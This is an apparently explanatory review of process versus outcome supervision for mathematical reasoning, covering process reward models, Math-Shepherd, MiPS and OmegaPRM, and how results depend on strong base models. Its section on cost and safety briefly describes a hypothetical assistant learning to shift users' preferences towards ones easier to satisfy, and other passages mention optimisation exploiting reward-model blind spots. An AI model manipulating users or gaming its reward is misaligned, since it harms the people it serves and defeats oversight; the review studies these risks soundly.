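# Automated process supervision for mathematical reasoning and its reliance on strong base models

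## Feedback on steps, feedback on answers, and where the base model enters

Process supervision trains a language model to reason by giving it feedback on whether each step of its written solution is correct. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on whether the final answer is right. Researchers have compared the two mostly on school and competition mathematics, where a program can check an answer against a key, but checking a step used to require a person who understood the problem. Since late 2023, much of the work has gone into replacing that person with software, usually another language model. This lowers the cost of step feedback, but it also makes the feedback depend on how good the models producing it already are at mathematics. Gains that researchers attribute to step feedback may therefore depend heavily on a strong base model.

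### A right answer through a wrong step

A small example comes from Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? Their model's solution, lightly shortened, ran:

1. He goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so that is 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
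2. "There are 2 days in a day", so that is 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days.
3. Final answer: 12.

The final answer, 12, is correct, so outcome supervision marks the whole solution correct, including the nonsensical reasoning. Process supervision marks step 1 correct and step 2 wrong. The multiplication is the one the problem needs, but the reason given for it is absurd, so a teacher could not give the solution to a pupil.

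Such solutions are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by open models of the time. When the final answer was right, the experts still found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of solutions to the hardest Olympiad-level set. Newer models have a related problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited to various frontier models came from guessing, numerical search or a similar shortcut. A model that guesses candidates and checks each one correctly may write no false step, so feedback on steps can miss this problem too.

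### Verifiers and their scores

In most of this research, the labels are used to train a second model, called a verifier, to score solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier to predict the label. Later papers call this kind of verifier an outcome reward model (ORM), because it scores a whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right. Cobbe and colleagues already noted that solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are labelled correct in the training data.

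A process reward model (PRM) scores each step instead. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for PRMs: ranking or guiding a language model's solutions when it answers a question, and rewarding its attempts during reinforcement learning.

Ranking whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose a PRM gives four steps the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Their product is about 0.26, their minimum is 0.4, and the last step's score is 0.8. The product can be read as the probability that every step is correct, but it penalizes long solutions. Five steps scored 0.95 each give a product of 0.77, and ten give 0.60. In practice, the choice between product and minimum may hardly matter. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum in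 *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first circulated in 2023.

The last-step rule suits verifiers trained on rollout labels. Many automated methods create these labels by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and counting how often it reaches the known answer. A verifier trained on them predicts eventual success, so it is closer to a value model than to a step checker. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that multiplying these predictions makes little sense, because they depend on one another and the last one already reflects the whole solution.

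### Choosing among many samples

A language model may give different answers to the same question. For example, out of five solutions, three might answer 12, with verifier scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and two might answer 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4.

| Method | How it works here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Three solutions against two | 12 |
| PRM-weighted voting | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.8 against 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 15 |
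| Best-of-N (N = 5) | Keep the solution with the highest score, 0.9 | 15 |
| pass@N (N = 5) | Count the problem as solved if any sample is right | Solved if the key says 12 or 15 |

The verifier does better than the vote if the correct answer is 15, and worse if it is 12. It is therefore important to compare any verifier with majority voting over the same samples. Voting needs no verifier or labels, and it is a strong baseline. For a 70-billion-parameter model that Uesato and colleagues had only prompted with five examples, voting over 96 samples cut the error rate from 77.7% for a single random sample to 41.5%.

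Pass@N is the upper limit on the accuracy a verifier can reach by choosing among N samples, since it cannot select an answer that the generator never wrote. With eight samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 66.2% for majority voting and 74.7% for pass@8 over seven benchmarks. A perfect verifier could therefore have improved on majority voting by 8.5 points here.

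Actual gains can be much smaller. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) compares majority voting with PRM-weighted voting on the 2025 AIME, an American competition, using the same 64 samples from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a newer and stronger small model. Majority voting reached 86.7% and PRM-weighted voting 87.5%. These figures average four runs over 30 problems, so the difference is one answer in 120.

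Evidence on whether weighted voting beats best-of-N is mixed. Weighted voting did better in *SCAN* (2025), a study of noisy step labels, and by about one percentage point in Uesato and colleagues' tests, but Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable benefit from combining votes with PRM scores. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then fell, presumably because a large enough set of solutions includes wrong ones that the verifier scores highly. There are also doubts about whether best-of-N measures step checking at all.

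### The benchmarks

Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced the harder MATH dataset in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It contains 12,500 high-school competition problems (7,500 for training, 5,000 for testing) with answers that a program can check, and covers seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The models they tested got between 3.0% and 6.9% right. MATH500 is a random subset of 500 MATH test problems that Lightman and colleagues held back when they moved the other 4,500 into their training data. Some of the 500 have probably leaked into later models' training data.

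These tests are still useful for comparing methods on small models, but they no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that they retired the competition problems on their MathArena platform and now draw questions from new research papers. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 80.6% on these questions.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. Human experts labeled its 3,400 solutions in the same way. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions (*a*), where it must name exactly the first wrong step, and its accuracy on correct solutions (*b*), where it must find nothing wrong.

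F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

One PRM in Zhang and colleagues' tests had *a* = 53.1 and *b* = 95.3 on the grade-school part, for an F1 of 68.2. A plain average would be 74.2. A verifier that approves everything has *b* = 100, *a* = 0 and an F1 of zero. Good step labels seem to matter a great deal for this score. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, a cheap substitute for step annotation, scored very low, and a Qwen PRM trained with additional large-scale step supervision had the best overall result.

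### The first two comparisons

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and process feedback, on GSM8K. For outcome feedback, they sampled solutions, kept those with the right answer and trained the model on them. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate human-written solutions. The final-answer error rates were close. With majority voting, they were 23.5% for outcome feedback and 22.3% for process feedback, and they fell to 16.6% and 14.8% when an ORM helped choose among the samples.

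The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% from the process-trained model. Both figures are rough, since they come from 200 problems per model, and the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to see the error or 31.7% if one was enough.

The same team also trained a PRM on 9,856 human step labels, but its final-answer error was only slightly lower than the ORM's (14.1% against 14.8%). The results may be similar partly because the PRM was initialised from the ORM's weights. More surprisingly, the ORM's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Apparently it was easier for the model to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer itself, at least on simple arithmetic. *Inducing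 Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases a training method on this effect. A model writes out its judgement of every step and gets better at checking steps, even though it is rewarded only for judging the final outcome correctly.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The team mostly showed labellers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current PRM rated highly, since the PRM had certainly made a mistake in judging these. Choosing from 1,860 samples per problem on MATH500, the PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, the ORM for 72.4% and majority voting for 69.6%.

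The PRM was 8.6 points better than the vote and 5.8 better than the ORM. The second margin is hard to interpret because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions, and the ORM on about ten times as many. The team therefore ran a cleaner test with small models, using the large PRM instead of human labellers to give the same solutions either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. This was already a sort of automated process supervision, since a GPT-4-based verifier labelled the training data for models pretrained with about 200 times less compute.

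Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the DeepMind result to the number of step labels. They argue that a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels, and that many step labels do better. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) responds with a proof that, if the training data cover the possible solutions well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. On that view, any gap comes from the algorithms used. But a polynomial factor can still be large for a long solution, so the theorem does not rule out a practical advantage for step labels.

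### Cost and safety

Step feedback is appealing partly because it provides more information per solution than answer feedback. Most attempts at a hard problem fail, so a verifier learns little from a label that marks another attempt as wrong, and more from one that shows where it went wrong. When there is no answer key, a human labeller can identify the first mistake with almost no extra work, because deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for it.

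The problem with human step labels is their total cost. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels for PRM800K before filtering. For ProcessBench, annotators with doctoral-level mathematics hesitated over Olympiad problems until they had reference solutions, and even then Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions being labeled, mostly because the annotators could not agree. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human evaluation also gets more expensive as models write longer reasoning. Outcome labels for mathematics cost almost nothing, and automation promised to bring the cost of step labels closer to that.

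The safety argument for feedback on steps is that a final result is only a proxy for good behaviour, and a model trained to produce that result may learn to do so without behaving well. Uesato and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an assistant that learns to shift its users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant gets no reward for the later change in preferences. Lightman and colleagues added that the safer method also performed better in their experiments, so developers would have no reason to avoid it.

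Mathematics is a weak test of this argument, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer anyway. The argument is also weaker when step labels are generated automatically. Lightman and colleagues favor process supervision because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, but a label computed from later final answers doesn't reflect anyone's endorsement of the step.

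### Four roles for a base model

A base model here is the existing model a method builds on. It may be only pretrained, like the GPT-4 model that Lightman and colleagues used, or instruction-tuned, like the Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues used, which had been trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. A method can use a base model at four points.

| Role | What the model does | Lightman and colleagues, large-scale study | Zhang and colleagues, final PRMs |
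|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Writes the candidate solutions | GPT-4, fine-tuned to write in steps | Qwen2-Math-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B and 72B |
| Completer | Continues a partial solution to the end so that its steps can get labels | None | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, eight continuations per step |
| Judge | States directly whether a step is correct | None; people did this | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
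| Starting weights of the verifier | Becomes the verifier through further training | GPT-4, after extra training on mathematical text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 72B-Instruct |

The choice of generator affects both the training solutions and the answers that the verifier later ranks, and the two generators can differ. A step can be mislabelled if a strong completer recovers from an error or a weak one fails after a correct step. A judge can only flag errors that it recognises, and the verifier's starting weights bring mathematical knowledge that the step labels don't supply. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, models from one company's family fill all four roles, so a blind spot they share could pass from the solutions into the labels and then into the verifier.

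When Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones.

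## Step labels from completed solutions: Math-Shepherd

Rollout labels are based on the idea that a step is probably sound if a model can still reach the right answer from it. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions this way and used the resulting PRM both to choose among solutions and to reward a model during reinforcement learning. The method doesn't require human annotators to label steps, but it does require an answer key and a model that can already solve a good share of the problems. Such labels are still widely used, according to *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026).

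### How a step gets its label

1. A generator writes several solutions to each training problem.
2. A script cuts each solution into steps.
3. For each step, a completer receives the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and finishes it *N* times.
4. A program compares the *N* final answers with the known answer and counts the matches, *k*.
5. The count becomes the step's label.
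6. A model learns to predict the labels, which makes it a PRM.

There are two ways to turn the count into a label:

hard label = 1 if *k* ≥ 1, and 0 if *k* = 0

soft label = *k* / *N*

Training minimizes the cross-entropy −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], summed over the steps, where *y* is a step's label and *p* is the PRM's score for that step.

Math-Shepherd illustrates the method with a competition problem. A polynomial *p*(*x*) of degree 4 has leading coefficient 1, and three of its roots are 1, 2 and 3. The task is to find *p*(0) + *p*(4), which is 24. A solution might correctly start by calling the missing root *r* and writing *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − *r*). If the completer finishes the solution from this step eight times and gets 24 five times, the step's soft label is 5/8, or 0.625, and its hard label is 1.

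Now suppose the second step gives *p*(0) as −6*r*, when it should be 6*r*. Seven of the eight completions carry the sign error forward and end in a wrong answer, but one recomputes *p*(0) and gets 24. The soft label drops to 0.125. The hard label is still 1, the same as for the correct first step, so it is a false positive. A false negative happens when a step is correct but the problem is too hard for the completer, which fails all eight times. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes both errors to the fact that the label depends on what the completer does next, and only indirectly on whether the step is right.

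*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a hard label overestimates the chance of success from a step because it records the best of the *N* attempts. Soft labels tend to be too low on difficult problems, where a limited completer rarely finds the answer even from a good step. They are also imprecise when *N* is small. If the true chance of success is 50%, a soft label from eight completions will typically be off by about 18 percentage points, and a PRM that fits it closely is partly fitting noise.

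Math-Shepherd used hard labels, mainly for convenience. It used one token to label steps that had potential and another to label steps that had none, so it could train the PRM as an ordinary language model.

The method takes much more compute than outcome labelling. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires generating 80 extra completions, while an outcome label requires none. Yuan and colleagues put the total compute, including training, at 38.8 times that of training on outcome labels alone. Later methods use less compute by searching for the first error instead of testing every step.

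### The models in each role

Most of the models were open ones from 2023: Meta's LLaMA2, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-67B, and LLemma, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text. MetaMATH is a training set of reworded and expanded GSM8K and MATH problems.

| Role | Model in Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|
| Generator of the training solutions | 7B and 13B models, fine-tuned on the GSM8K and MATH training sets; 15 solutions per problem from each |
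| Generator of the test solutions | LLaMA2-70B, LLemma-34B and DeepSeek-67B, fine-tuned on MetaMATH |
| Completer | LLemma-7B, with *N* = 8 |
| Judge | None; a program compares final answers |
| Starting weights of the verifier | LLaMA2-70B for GSM8K and LLemma-34B for MATH; Mistral-7B for reinforcement learning |

After removing duplicates, the team had about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The generators were trained on the worked solutions in the two training sets, many of them written by people. The method therefore still relies on human reasoning about the same problems, although it doesn't need people to label each step.

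### How accurate the labels are

*Math-Shepherd* compares its automatic labels with manual annotations of 160 steps from the GSM8K training set. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and four completions per step, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. With a sample of 160, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The agreement rate also depends on how many of the steps were correct, since a labeller that marked every step correct would score well if most of them were.

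The team produced its training labels with a different set-up, using LLemma-7B as the completer and eight completions per step. These labels may well have been less accurate than those in the check, where larger LLaMA2 completers gave better labels than smaller ones and the accuracy of hard labels fell when *N* rose above four. A wrong step gets a hard label of 1 if any completion recovers from the error, so more completions make this mistake more likely. If the completer recovers 10% of the time, the step gets a hard label of 1 in 34% of cases with four completions and 57% with eight. The paper's discussion of limitations nevertheless treats more completions as a way to get better labels. That fits the results for soft labels, which moved closer to the human ones as *N* grew.

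*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a statistical account of the problem. Suppose that, before any completions are sampled, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A step with one success in eight completions then has an expected success rate of 20%, and a step with seven successes has an expected rate of 80%. Both steps get a hard label of 1, but the first label is much more likely to be wrong. Positive hard labels are therefore least reliable when they are based on only one or two successes.

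*Athena* (2025) reports a similar pattern for completer size on problems with images. Hard labels from a weak completer were 78.2% accurate, and those from a strong one were 83.4% accurate. On the steps where the two agreed, accuracy was 94.1%.

For the Math-Shepherd check, the team fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B on two versions of the GSM8K training set, one complete and one without the questions that the 160 steps came from. The completer trained on the reduced set produced labels that were markedly further from the human ones. The difference in training set size cannot explain much of this gap, because the team had removed at most 160 of roughly 7,500 questions, and the rest were of the same type. A more likely explanation is that the completer was better at finishing solutions to problems whose solutions it had studied. The team concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance.

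This is feasible for GSM8K and MATH, which come with worked solutions. For a problem that no model has seen, someone would have to supply the solution first or accept worse labels. At worst, the completer never reaches the answer, and every step is labeled 0 whether it is right or wrong. Rollout labels are therefore least informative on new and difficult problems, where a step checker would be most useful. The 86% is best read as accuracy on easy problems the completer had seen in training.

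### Results against majority voting

The team sampled 256 solutions to each test problem and compared several ways of choosing an answer. The PRM's score for a solution was its lowest step score. These are the percentages of MATH500 problems solved:

| Generator | Majority voting | ORM-weighted voting | PRM, best-of-256 | PRM-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 42.0 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
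| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 45.4 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The PRM beat majority voting with all three generators, but the margin for DeepSeek-67B, the strongest, was only 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500. Combining the PRM with majority voting raised that margin to 2.7 points.

The ORM column helps separate the value of step labels from the value of having any verifier. For DeepSeek-67B, weighting the votes with an ORM gained 1.6 points, and replacing the ORM with the PRM added 1.1. For LLaMA2-70B, the ORM gained 2.6 points and the PRM another 3.2. Step labels therefore account for about 41% of the total gain for DeepSeek-67B and 55% for LLaMA2-70B. Their share was smaller on GSM8K, where best-of-256 with an ORM raised DeepSeek-67B from 88.2% to 92.6%, and the PRM reached 93.3%.

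The large gain for LLaMA2-70B may also come partly from the verifier's starting weights. On MATH, the verifier was a LLemma-34B, which had more mathematical training than LLaMA2-70B and whose own voted answers scored 4.8 points higher. The ORM started from the same weights but produced a smaller gain, so the starting weights can't explain all of it.

Math-Shepherd also reports results on a Hungarian school-leaving exam, whose 33 questions come from outside the two datasets. LLemma-34B scored 46 points with a single answer per question, 54 when an ORM chose among 256 solutions, and 63 when the PRM chose. The PRM's nine-point lead over the ORM is the paper's best evidence that the step signal generalizes to new problems. But the exam is very short, and the comparison leaves out majority voting.

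The released PRM did less well with newer generators. Yuan and colleagues tested the 7B version on MATH500 with 64 samples per problem. It raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 63.2% for a single answer to 65.6%, while their own reimplementation of the method reached 68.8%. As a control, they ranked solutions by the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned to the steps, without training it as a reward model on their data. Averaged over three generators and three sample sizes, this control scored 45.8% and the released Math-Shepherd PRM scored 45.6%, so using a newer base model apparently helped as much as training an older one on 440,000 labelled solutions.

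### A small verifier and a large generator

*Math-Shepherd* also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier, using LLaMA2 models on GSM8K. A large PRM helped a small generator a great deal. But when a 7B PRM chose among a 70B generator's solutions, the results were worse than majority voting.

When the generator improves, more of its samples are right, so the vote gets better and the verifier has a higher baseline to beat. The remaining errors also get harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this second effect with 15 models that each solved problems and judged the others' solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake,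 such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. These verifiers were language models that wrote out a judgement, so the percentages may not apply to PRMs, but the reason for the difference probably does.

Best-of-N makes the problem worse, because it returns a wrong answer if the verifier ranks even one polished but incorrect solution above the rest. In a majority vote, that solution would add only one vote out of 256.

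This does not conflict with the finding by Cobbe and colleagues that a large generator with a small verifier outperforms a small generator with a large verifier. They compared total accuracy, which a large generator raises by itself. The Math-Shepherd result is about how the verifier changes the accuracy of a vote over the same samples, and a small verifier can lower that accuracy.

### Rewarding each step in reinforcement learning

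Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes solutions, a reward model scores them, and PPO makes the better ones more likely in small updates. An ORM gives one reward at the end of the solution, while the PRM in Math-Shepherd's step-by-step version gives one at the end of every step.

The main experiment started from a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on MetaMATH and used another Mistral-7B as the reward model. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer per problem and includes a simpler method in which the model trains on its own correct solutions.

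| Training after MetaMATH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Step-by-step PPO with the PRM | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step-by-step PPO gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on MATH. PPO with an ORM gained 3.9 and 2.7, so step rewards account for a little over a third of the improvement. The ORM is a learned model that can misjudge answers, so the experiment does not show how step rewards would compare with checking each answer against the key.

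Adding verification after PPO raises accuracy on MATH from 33.0% to 43.5%, the headline result. Most of the gain comes from sampling many solutions, since a plain majority vote over the same samples gets 42.3%. Selecting answers with the PRM alone gets 41.1%, although before PPO it beat the vote, 37.3% to 35.1%. PPO thus improved majority voting by 7.2 points but PRM selection by only 3.8.

According to the developers, the original PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model. It had learned from solutions by weaker models. A second reason is probably that PPO pushes a model towards solutions that score well with the reward model, so the errors that the reward model detects become rarer while the others survive. A PRM that learned from the same labels then has to rank solutions whose remaining errors are the ones it is least able to detect. A vote avoids this problem because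 it ignores the scores. The PRM still helped a little when used to weight the votes, but weighting them with an ORM gave 43.1%, so the step labels added only 0.4 points.

### Soft labels in a parallel method

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), a team mostly at Google, independently developed nearly the same method, which they call model-induced process supervision (MiPS) in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*. They used two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, S and the larger L, and had the same model generate and complete the solutions. They sampled 32 completions per step for GSM8K and eight for MATH, with no judge. In the MATH experiment, the verifier started from PaLM 2-S, although PaLM 2-L wrote and completed the solutions.

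The main difference from Math-Shepherd is that MiPS trains on soft labels. This affects how to turn step scores into a score for the solution. Soft labels often understate how good a correct step is, because the completer fails for reasons of its own. Under the minimum rule, the most understated step decides the fate of the whole solution. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend rules that give more weight to high scores, including simply taking the highest. Hard labels overstate, so for them the minimum should work better. A small experiment on GSM8K with three 7B models bore this out:

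| Labels and scoring rule | LLemma | LLemma, fine-tuned on MetaMATH | Mistral, fine-tuned on MetaMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, maximum | 54.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Soft, minimum | 51.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard, maximum | 50.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Hard, minimum (as in Math-Shepherd) | 52.4% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

Soft labels with the maximum beat Math-Shepherd's combination each time, by 1.1 to 2.3 points. But soft labels are not better under every scoring rule. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, they got 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft labels in best-of-8.

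It is surprising that rating a solution by its highest step score works, since one good step does not make up for a bad one. It works partly because the PRM gave early steps low scores, so the highest score usually came from near the end. Wang and colleagues found that other rules did best when they counted only the last few steps and worse when they included early ones. Even the last step's score alone was more accurate than an ORM, although the team had generated extra solutions to train the ORM. The step labels may therefore have helped partly by giving the verifier more varied training examples, which improved its scoring of whole solutions.

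MiPS gained 0.67 points over an ORM on GSM8K and 4.16 on MATH. Compared with majority voting, however, the verifiers did better on GSM8K than on MATH. On GSM8K, with PaLM 2-S in every role, majority voting scored 78.7%, the ORM 89.5% and a PRM 90.5%, so step labels accounted for one point of the PRM's nearly 12-point gain over voting. On MATH, both verifiers did worse than majority voting. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the smaller PaLM 2-S was ranking solutions from the larger PaLM 2-L.

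Problem difficulty also seems to matter. On GSM8K, a PaLM 2-S verifier scored 92.6%, compared with 89.4% for the vote, even when the larger PaLM 2-L generated the test solutions. A small verifier can evidently be useful with a larger generator when the arithmetic is easy.

### The claim to beat human labels

With LLaMA2-70B as the generator on MATH, a verifier trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels outperformed one trained on the human step labels of PRM800K. The result suggested that automatic labels could replace human ones with no loss, but the developers attributed it to differences in the training data, not to more accurate labels. Their dataset was about four times as large. The solutions in PRM800K also came from GPT-4, which writes differently from a LLaMA model and makes different mistakes, so the verifier trained on them had learned from solutions unlike those it had to judge.

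Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran into the second problem too. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, they found PRM800K "largely ineffective" for their PaLM 2 models. Even best-of-N exploited the resulting PRM by picking solutions the PRM overrated. They blamed the difference between GPT-4's solutions and their own model's, and switched to rollout labels on PaLM 2 solutions. With these labels, their PRM consistently beat an ORM.

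Both cases support the narrower claim that noisy labels on a generator's own solutions can be more useful than careful labels on another model's solutions. This is an advantage of automation, because a team can relabel for each new generator without hiring anyone. Comparing the labels themselves, however, would require human and automatic labels on the same solutions.

Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on each dataset and testing both PRMs on solutions by a Qwen model. Neither dataset contained solutions from Qwen models, though the GPT-4 solutions in the human-labeled dataset may have resembled them more than the solutions in Math-Shepherd, which came from smaller models. In best-of-8 over seven benchmarks, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels averaged 64.3% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%, both below the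 66.2% of majority voting. The PRM trained on human labels scored far better at finding errors on ProcessBench.

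## Finding the first error by tree search: OmegaPRM

Math-Shepherd's labelling takes a lot of computation because it generates eight completions for every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which reduces this computation by looking only for the first wrong step and by keeping the completions from each check so that later searches can start from them. The team, at Google DeepMind and Google, trained PRMs on 1.5 million step labels produced this way. They use the search only to make labels, and at test time the PRM weights votes among complete solutions.

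### Halving a wrong solution

Lightman and colleagues' labellers stopped at the first mistake, and OmegaPRM automates that practice. It starts from a solution with a wrong final answer:

1. The completer receives the first half of the solution and finishes it eight times.
2. If at least one completion reaches the known answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and looks for the error in the second half. If none does, it looks in the first half.
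3. It cuts the remaining part in half again, and continues until that part is short enough to count as one step.

Luo and colleagues aimed to divide a solution into 16 pieces. Checking every piece with eight completions takes 16 × 8 = 128 rollouts. Repeatedly halving the solution to find the first error takes only log₂ 16 = 4 checks, or about 32 rollouts. The saving grows with length, so a solution of 64 pieces would need 48 rollouts instead of 512.

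The paper's example is a solution whose first error is at step 7. The positions of the checks suggest that it has eight steps.

| Check | Completions that reach the answer | Where the first error must be |
|---|---|---|
| After step 4 | 25% | Steps 5 to 8 |
| After step 6 | 50% | Step 7 or 8 |
| After step 7 | 0% | Step 7 |

The success rate rises between the first two checks, probably because steps 5 and 6 leave less of the solution for the completer to generate. It then drops to zero at the error.

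This procedure assumes that a completer never recovers from a wrong step and always succeeds at least once after a correct one. Luo and colleagues state this assumption, but violating it does more harm here than in Math-Shepherd, because each check determines which half of the solution the search ignores. Suppose the first error were at step 3 and the completer recovered from it in 10% of attempts. The check after step 4 would then have a 57% chance of at least one success. A success would move the search on to steps 5 to 8, and it would wrongly label one of them as the first error. If the algorithm checked every step separately, a mistaken result would affect only one label.

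Completers do make such repairs. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) show a completer reaching the right answer after continuing from a solution with an obvious error in its sixth step. They therefore use a stricter test, in which a step passes only if the completers' estimated success rate after it is more than half their rate from the question alone. If the completers solve the question 60% of the time, their rate after the step must exceed 30%, whereas OmegaPRM would accept one success in eight.

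Sun and colleagues also compared binary search with checking steps in order, using 800 wrong solutions of about ten steps each. Checking in order took about 210,000 rollouts, and binary search took 134,000, or 36% fewer. The reduction was well below the theoretical 75%, partly because the solutions were shorter than in the theoretical case and partly because checking in order also stopped at the first error. It needed 5.3 checks on average, compared with 3.3 for binary search. Their own version of binary search used 70,000 rollouts, mainly because it generated fewer for easy problems. It also started the search earlier in solutions to hard problems, where the first error tends to come sooner, but this hardly reduced the number of checks.

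### A tree of stored rollouts

One search produces about 32 completions. Math-Shepherd would discard them after counting the right answers, but OmegaPRM stores them because each wrong completion gives another wrong solution whose opening steps have already passed a check. In the example, 25% success after step 4 means that two of eight completions were right and six were wrong. The six wrong solutions share the first four steps and differ after that, so a new search on any of them can begin at step 5.

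The stored solutions form a tree. Each node is the question plus the steps written so far, and each edge is the step, or run of steps, that leads to the next node. For every node *s*, the algorithm records the number of visits *N*(*s*) and the share of completions that reach the answer, MC(*s*). It also gives each stored rollout *r* a value:

Q(*s*, *r*) = α^(1 − MC(*s*)) × β^(len(*r*)/*L*)

Here len(*r*) is the rollout's length in tokens, and the team set α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and *L* = 500. A second term favours nodes that the search has rarely visited:

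U(*s*) = *c* × √(Σ*N*(*sᵢ*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*)), with *c* = 0.125

The sum counts visits to all the nodes. The algorithm next searches the rollout with the highest Q + U, considering only rollouts from nodes where some completions succeed and some fail.

For example, two rollouts might each be 250 tokens long. The first starts from a node where seven of eight completions succeed, so its Q is 0.5^0.125 × 0.9^0.5 = 0.87. The second starts from a node where only one of eight succeeds, so its Q is 0.52. If the search has made 16 visits, including three to the first node and none to the second, U is 0.125 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The totals are 0.995 and 1.017, so the algorithm picks the second rollout, though it would have picked the first if the visit counts had been equal.

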